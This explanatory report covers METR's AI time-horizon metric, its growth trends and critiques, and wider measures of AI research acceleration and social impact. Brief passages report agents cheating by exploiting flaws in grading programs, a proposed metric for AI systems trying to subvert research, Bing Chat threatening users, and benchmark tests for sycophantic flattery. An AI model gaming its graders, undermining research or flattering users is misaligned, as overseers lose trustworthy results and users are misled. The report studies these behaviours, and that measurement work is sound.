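METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

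The measure was a response to the fact that models did well on exam questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often had the skills for each single step but struggled to string many together. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent completes it, and it did predict this on METR's tasks.

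### From tasks to a curve

METR starts by building a set of tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task might be to write a function that meets a specification or to train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). Every task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

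METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt a task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for three people is the cube root of the product. If they take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The ordinary mean is 2 hours 20 minutes, because the slowest person affects it more. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

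METR next chooses an agent program to run the model and adjusts it on a small, separate set of tasks. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Some agents cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program that grades them. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs and decide how to grade them. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

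Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The number α reflects the agent's general level, and the slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that the logarithm of human time replaces an estimated difficulty. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that one kind of task doesn't dominate the fit.

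The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. At that point the left side of the formula is zero, so log₂(t) = α / β. At 80% the left side is log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386, which gives:

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386 / β)

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Suppose its slope was 0.6. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by 0.55 (e^−0.6), and the curve predicts:

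| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 86% |
| 34 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 35% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 23% |

The 80% horizon works out at about 28 minutes (137 / 2^2.31). tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that METR's actual figure was 25 minutes, so the real slope was a little under 0.6. A headline that gives only the 137-minute figure omits that the 80% horizon is less than a fifth as long.

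At a 99% success rate, the same curve gives a horizon of about 41 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks. Such tasks are hard to design and to time people on, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

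The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an AI can do. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Horizons in other fields also differ from those in software. METR found similar exponential growth in several of these fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

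Even among METR's own tasks of similar length, a model's chance of success varies widely, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If success depended only on how long a task takes people, and attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Whether an agent can do a given task therefore depends in large part on something other than the task's length. Repeating the same tasks also adds much less precision than adding new ones would.

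### Seven months, then four, then 3.6

In METR's first results, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date and only then plots the horizons against time, so the method doesn't force the growth to be exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for that period much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

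Growth then sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon was 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 110 for xAI's Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours.

When models' time horizons reached five hours, METR had few tasks long enough to measure them. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in its original set took people eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 raised that number to 31. METR (2026) reported that this narrowed the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. Such estimates are used for 29% of all 228 tasks,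 which works out to 84% of the long tasks and about 20% of those under eight hours. The human times are therefore least reliable for the long tasks, where the newest models succeed at some and fail at others. METR also acknowledged that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

The new tasks were hard enough to measure the best models for only a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which at four months each is more than a year of progress. The upper bound is further from the estimate than the lower bound because the model failed too few long tasks to show where its limit lay. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and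 warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no more models until November.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it was even for a specialist to forecast from the trend. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours. At the long-run pace, the best horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra allowed for faster growth and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached half of the 24 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

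METR's next measurement came on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the tasks to up to 200 hours of human work, or five working weeks, and found a doubling time of 3.6 months (95% interval 2.1 to 4.9). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

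An interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months may look narrow, but small differences in doubling time compound quickly. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 40-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (the original trend) | 3.3 times | 130 hours |
| 4.9 months (upper end of the interval) | 5.5 times | 220 hours |
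| 3.6 months (central estimate) | 10 times | 400 hours |
| 2.1 months (lower end of the interval) | 52 times | 2,100 hours |

METR's data are therefore compatible with time horizons growing by a factor of about 5 to 50 a year. A company planning for the end of 2027 would have to allow for agents that can finish anywhere from five weeks to a year of work. At the central estimate, horizons would grow from 40 hours to 200 in about eight months, and METR would again have no tasks long enough to measure the new models.

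The whole interval lies below seven months, which is good evidence that growth is faster than the original trend. It doesn't show that growth was faster in 2026 than in 2025, since the 135-day doubling time of 2025 falls inside it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) obscured the speedup by giving the doubling time in the original chart as four months, which made 3.6 months look like a continuation of the same trend. METR first published a doubling time of seven months, so the pace has nearly doubled.

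### Tasks that need judgment

A program can grade every task in Time Horizon 1.1, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. Horizons may therefore have grown faster than AI's ability to do work whose quality is uncertain or takes months to become clear, such as choosing a research direction.

Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks of this second kind. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's own use, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

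Faisal reports that METR rated the best result on the design task, from Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that nothing was useful, unless the bar was lower than a design METR would actually adopt. Either way, the models improved. But the ratings only rank designs, so nobody can use them to calculate a doubling time or to tell how far "borderline above" is from a design METR would use.

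The design task has an advantage over automatic grading because the people who would have used the work scored it, but it shows only what one organisation's staff think of work in their own speciality. METR had only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, welcomed the attempt but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on METR's original tasks.

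### Does human time measure difficulty?

Measuring an AI's ability in hours of work makes sense only if the time a task takes a person is consistently related to its difficulty for an AI. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve *f*, which may bend but never fall:

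log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The same *f* converts human time to difficulty for every model. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore represents much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

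To check that the bend was not just an accident of the sample, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and used four groups to predict success on the fifth. They compared two versions of their method with a variant of METR's formula that gives every model the same slope, which earlier work for METR had found to predict better than the original. Both versions had smaller errors than this variant on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the old and new curves were nearly the same.

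The correction therefore matters more for the early part of the trend than for its latest points. The estimate of four minutes for GPT-4's horizon is uncertain, because in that range a tiny difference in ability corresponds to a large difference in minutes. The estimate for a model with a horizon of several hours hardly depends on which formula the analyst uses.

The second version of their method gives each model an ability score as well as a new horizon. Their strangest result is that these scores, once rescaled into minutes, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than the new horizons did. METR's straight line had apparently smoothed over the flat stretch, so its chart tracked ability closely but converted some of it into the wrong number of minutes. The chart therefore probably doesn't exaggerate progress during the GPT-4 years, though the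 minutes are less reliable if taken literally.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They set out conditions that any such scale has to meet, but tested only whether human time predicts difficulty and whether it does so equally well at every task length. They assumed without testing that the tasks represent real work, that a single number can describe a model's ability, and that the human times are accurate and mean the same thing from task to task. Outside software, human time does not always predict difficulty. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time had little to do with whether models succeeded. Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, found that it also predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

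The same problem could recur with longer tasks. The tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed end at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If it is flat between, say, 50 and 200 hours, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from one week of work to five. Plotting each task's estimated difficulty against the time it takes humans would show such a flat stretch, but METR's straight-line formula would not.

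### Errors in the human times

METR calculates time horizons as if the time each task takes a human were known exactly, even when that time comes from one or two successful attempts or an expert's guess. In a LessWrong post of 29 November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and their doubling times.

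The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Including the random uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes could then be anything from one hour to more than five.

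Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, which would put GPT-5's between 2 hours 55 minutes and 3 hours 21 minutes. METR averages only the successful attempts, but people who give up or get a wrong answer would probably have needed longer than those who succeed, which would make the recorded times and the horizons too short. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because professionals who already know a project would finish faster than its contractors. The two corrections don't simply cancel, because the first concerns how long a task takes a typical newcomer and the second how long it takes someone who already does that work.

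Doubling times are robust because an error that affects all tasks equally has no effect on them. Suppose the best horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If every human time is half of what it should be, the horizon really rose from 2 hours to 32, and that is still four doublings. An error that grows with the length of the task is different:

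| Error in the human times | Corrected rise in 16 months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 16 hours | 4 months |
| All times half the true value | 2 to 32 hours | 4 months |
| Only the long tasks' times half the true value | 1 to 32 hours | 3.2 months |
| Only the long tasks' times twice the true value | 1 to 8 hours | 5.3 months |

ErnestScribbler describes one error of this kind that the available data could not rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times recorded for those tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent models would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data to test this.

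Estimated times could introduce a similar error. Experts may guess too high or too low when estimating how long a five-week task takes, and few people have ever done the task and could correct them. This matters more for the November results than for earlier ones, since Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. A consistent mistake on the longest tasks would shift the 3.6-month figure, and running the agents more often would not reveal it. Researchers could detect the mistake by timing people on even a few of these tasks, though each 200-hour attempt takes a specialist five weeks.

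## From test results to real work

Even if we knew exactly how long each task takes a human, a time horizon would only describe how agents do on self-contained tasks that can be graded. An accountant's task often comes with incomplete instructions and depends on what a colleague agreed with the client last spring. A test score can therefore overstate how useful a model is at work. It can also understate the model's usefulness, because a worker can choose to give the model only the jobs it does well, answer its questions, and fix a draft that would have failed a test.

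Scores also leave out the time people spend checking. Suppose a task takes a professional *H* minutes. A model attempts it in *M* minutes, the professional reviews the attempt in *R* minutes, and the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If the professional redoes every failed task from scratch, the expected time is:

M + R + (1 − p)H

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made this calculation in *GDPval*, a study of professional tasks. The tasks took people 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result took 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals and did at least as well as them on 39% of tasks. If people reviewed every result and redid the other 61% of tasks themselves, the expected time was about 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), only 11% less than without the model. Even a model that never failed would make the work only 3.6 times as fast, unless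 people spent less time reviewing.

### Work graded by professionals

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare a model's result with a human's, without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4.

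A rate of 83% doesn't mean the model can do 83% of a job. Each GDPval task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt, with no colleague to consult. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to less than half their length, so that the model had to work out more of the context, GPT-5 did worse. The grading is also noisy, since professional graders agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons.

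The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, made up of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animations and video games. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Common failures included corrupt files and missing parts.

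GDPval and the Remote Labor Index produced very different results about a month apart, partly because the index's freelance projects were longer and often required video, sound or 3D models. The index also gives no credit for a project that is nearly finished, even if a freelancer could complete it in an hour. Its first results predate all the leading models of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of what agents can do now.

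For software, METR compared the two kinds of grading in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted this figure because maintainers also reject some good work, accepting only 68% of the human-written solutions that the projects had adopted. The agents could not respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would, so the study probably understates how much of their work could eventually be used.

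### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much faster or better people work with an AI agent's help, which grading the agent's own work doesn't show. The study randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, or randomly selects the tasks on which they can use it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

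The slowdown applies to 16 people who knew their projects extremely well and used tools from early 2025. Their mistaken self-assessment may matter more today, because companies often estimate the benefits of AI by asking staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

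METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true speed-up was larger, because some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot.

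Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 10% and for the other half by 60%. If all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 35%. But if the developer won't risk having to do the second half by hand and submits only the first half, the trial measures a saving of 10%. As AI becomes more useful, people withhold more work and the trial understates the benefit by more.

Many developers also run several agents at once. Someone who supervises three agents for two hours may record two hours for each task, which adds up to six. METR therefore now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is exploring alternatives, such as estimating time savings from transcripts of agents' work.

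Selection is less of a problem when an experimenter sets the tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices carry out a set of procedures in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet and AI models, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of procedures, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Chance can easily explain this difference.

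Those percentages represent four and five people, respectively. If AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected it only about one time in four. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and in a pooled estimate it was 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Uplift studies are also slow. This trial's results appeared more than six months after the models it tested.

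### Company records

Companies can track real work continuously without asking anyone to stop using AI. But Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies that build it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how the company measures its researchers' use of agents. An AI classifier examines each session, estimates how long a person would have taken and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. Researchers often had to intervene, including at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

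A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished delegated tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks also changed. Suppose agents always succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, although the agents have not improved. The overall rate can also fall as agents improve, if researchers respond by giving them harder work. The mix matters because success varies so much between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded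 on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI could separate improvements in agents from changes in the mix by publishing success rates for a fixed mix of tasks.

Other company figures measure activity. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this is running time, so it doesn't mean research went three times as fast. By October the figure was 5.7 workdays per researcher, and the median researcher's agent use came to $2,400 a day at list prices. In interviews, researchers still criticised the agents' research judgment.

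At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half stays the same, the whole job takes 56% as long (0.5 + 0.5 / 8), so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Computing power can also limit research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that experiments per OpenAI researcher had nearly levelled off while use of agents rose sharply.

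### Research acceleration at Anthropic

An outside evaluator with access to a company's records can check them and publish its own conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed staff about 15 times and studied data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

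METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

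METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). AI's share is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody can observe Anthropic developing the same models without AI.

On LessWrong, nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic had no such break until late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This could explain the size and timing of Anthropic's break without assuming that AI helped with the research. The explanation would be less convincing if Anthropic's pace kept rising, because OpenAI's stayed roughly steady after its own break.

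The data also fit a mixture of causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change, but argues that unreleased models rule this out. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI systems develop better AI systems.) dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace fitted quite well.

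Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can see little of the evidence for them.

Anthropic's private account differed in emphasis from its public one. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold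 for such acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

### Proposed metrics for automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track several metrics together, because each one alone is ambiguous. For example, if AI takes over research work, a company will probably spend a larger share of its research budget on computing and a smaller share on staff. But computing's share would also rise if chips became more expensive. Records of how researchers spend their time would help distinguish the two explanations.

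Their other metrics cover whether people can still supervise the work:

- how often AI makes or informs high-stakes decisions
- what AI systems have permission to do without approval
- how many faults in AI-written work reviewers missed and found only later
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research process

A company has more reason to worry if its use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the number of missed faults both rise than if only one does. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare the automation of safety research with that of capabilities research. They recommend that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

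Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: the share of research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counts successes among the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic estimates a share of all the work. For a valid comparison, the two companies would have to apply one definition to similar samples of tasks.

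### The dispute over real-world horizons

OpenAI's records also allow a comparison with METR's time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates models' 80% horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and says it is growing.

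The published success rates allow a rough check. Applying METR's formula to the two time ranges, and treating each as a single task length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives:

| Implied horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and hardly grew. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's latest trend. Naam's claim of slow growth therefore depends on choosing the 80% horizon. The 80% figures in the table are also extrapolations to tasks far shorter than two hours. The claim of a large gap is better supported, because the best models METR tested had reached a horizon of about a working week (40 hours), which is 18 times the 50% horizon at OpenAI.

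Naam's critics have objected that the Epoch index may not be the best basis for the comparison. This is a fair point about the exact ratio, since Naam did not take the horizons from METR's own tests of the models. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which involves the best models from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares estimates for the same models.

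Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, for instance because the agent lacks access to a file. Such failures matter most at high success rates. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 54% and 41% of the possible ones in October. The 80% horizon would then be about 33 minutes instead of 16, which would narrow the gap, but most of it would remain.

A difference in how the two organisations count human time could explain much more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project. In its original 2025 study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of a researcher who already knows the code, the same task counts as much longer on METR's scale. Dividing the 33-fold gap by 5 to 18 would reduce it to about 2 to 7 times. OpenAI could test this by timing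 its own researchers and newcomers on a random sample of delegated tasks.

More realistic tests could also narrow the gap between test results and real work. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can grade them, and credits METR with working to correct this. Models did poorly on the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added, which is consistent with Naam's argument but doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the choice of tasks. For now, a manager deciding what to delegate should rely on success rates from similar work rather than on a time horizon measured on benchmarks.

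## Choosing indicators of social effects

Success rates on work tasks help a manager decide what to delegate, but they don't show how AI affects customers, colleagues or the public. Suppose a program translates 95% of medical sentences correctly at each of two clinics. The first never had interpreters, so its patients benefit because the clinic can talk to more of them. The second dismisses its interpreters, and its patients may be worse off because they have to cope with the 5% of sentences the program gets wrong.

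### Why technical metrics miss social effects

Developers usually test a model in isolation, but its social effects depend on who uses it, how many people do, what it replaces and how others respond. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) therefore divides evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For false information, a capability test measures how often a model makes false statements. A study of human interaction examines whether people believe them, which may depend on whether an app labels its text as AI-generated. A study of systemic impact looks for changes in, for example, public trust in the news, which also depends on whether a country has fact-checking institutions.

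An effect can be too rare to find in a study of users and still be large across a society. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have a 90% chance of finding no cases. At the same rate, it would harm 50,000 people among 500 million users.

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few studied users or society. Researchers have since run more studies of people, such as the uplift trials in programming and biology, but these measure how well participants do a task rather than what happens to anyone else.

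Performance scores also leave out the resources an AI system uses and the harm it can do. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists data, computing and human oversight among the resources, and lost privacy and fading skills among the harms to users and outsiders. One of its examples is the automated call centre, where companies saved on wages by using phone menus and voice recognition, but customers lost time and got frustrated. Suppose automation saves the company $4 a call but takes ten extra minutes of the caller's time, worth $5 at $30 an hour. The company and the caller together are then $1 worse off per call, even if the software recognises 99% of words.

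### The bias towards what is easy to study

Some harms are much easier to measure than others, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this biases the evidence. For example, it is fairly easy to find openly hostile statements about a social group and train a model not to make them, but the model may still subtly associate different groups with different traits. A company that counts only hostile statements could then report that it had removed the bias.

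Tests with "safety" in their name can have the same problem. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that many benchmarks of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

The evidence also depends on what companies disclose and on what has already gone wrong. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, but the company never published a report on the causes. Registers of AI incidents contain only what somebody noticed and reported. A short record without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes in nine attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

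Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, because a government that waits for strong evidence will neglect whatever is hard to study. Bommasani and other researchers, whom they criticise, want governments to have strong evidence before adopting policies that require a heavy commitment. A government could accept both arguments by requiring companies to report more while postponing costly restrictions. The bias in the evidence is a good reason to look for hidden harms, but it doesn't show how large they are or which restriction would reduce them.

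### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, from October 2026, is an attempt to measure something closer to people's lives than ability. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned expert proposals and existing tests into 809 metrics, grouped into 26 benchmarks. Of the metrics, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as excessively flattering them.

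For each metric, an AI model plays a user in a conversation of up to six turns and tries to make the tested model fail. Another AI model then judges whether the behaviour the metric measures occurred. Each of the 809 metrics has three scenarios, in versions for a teenage and an adult user, so testing ten models took 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviour (30–68%) than in showing desirable behaviour (59–75%).

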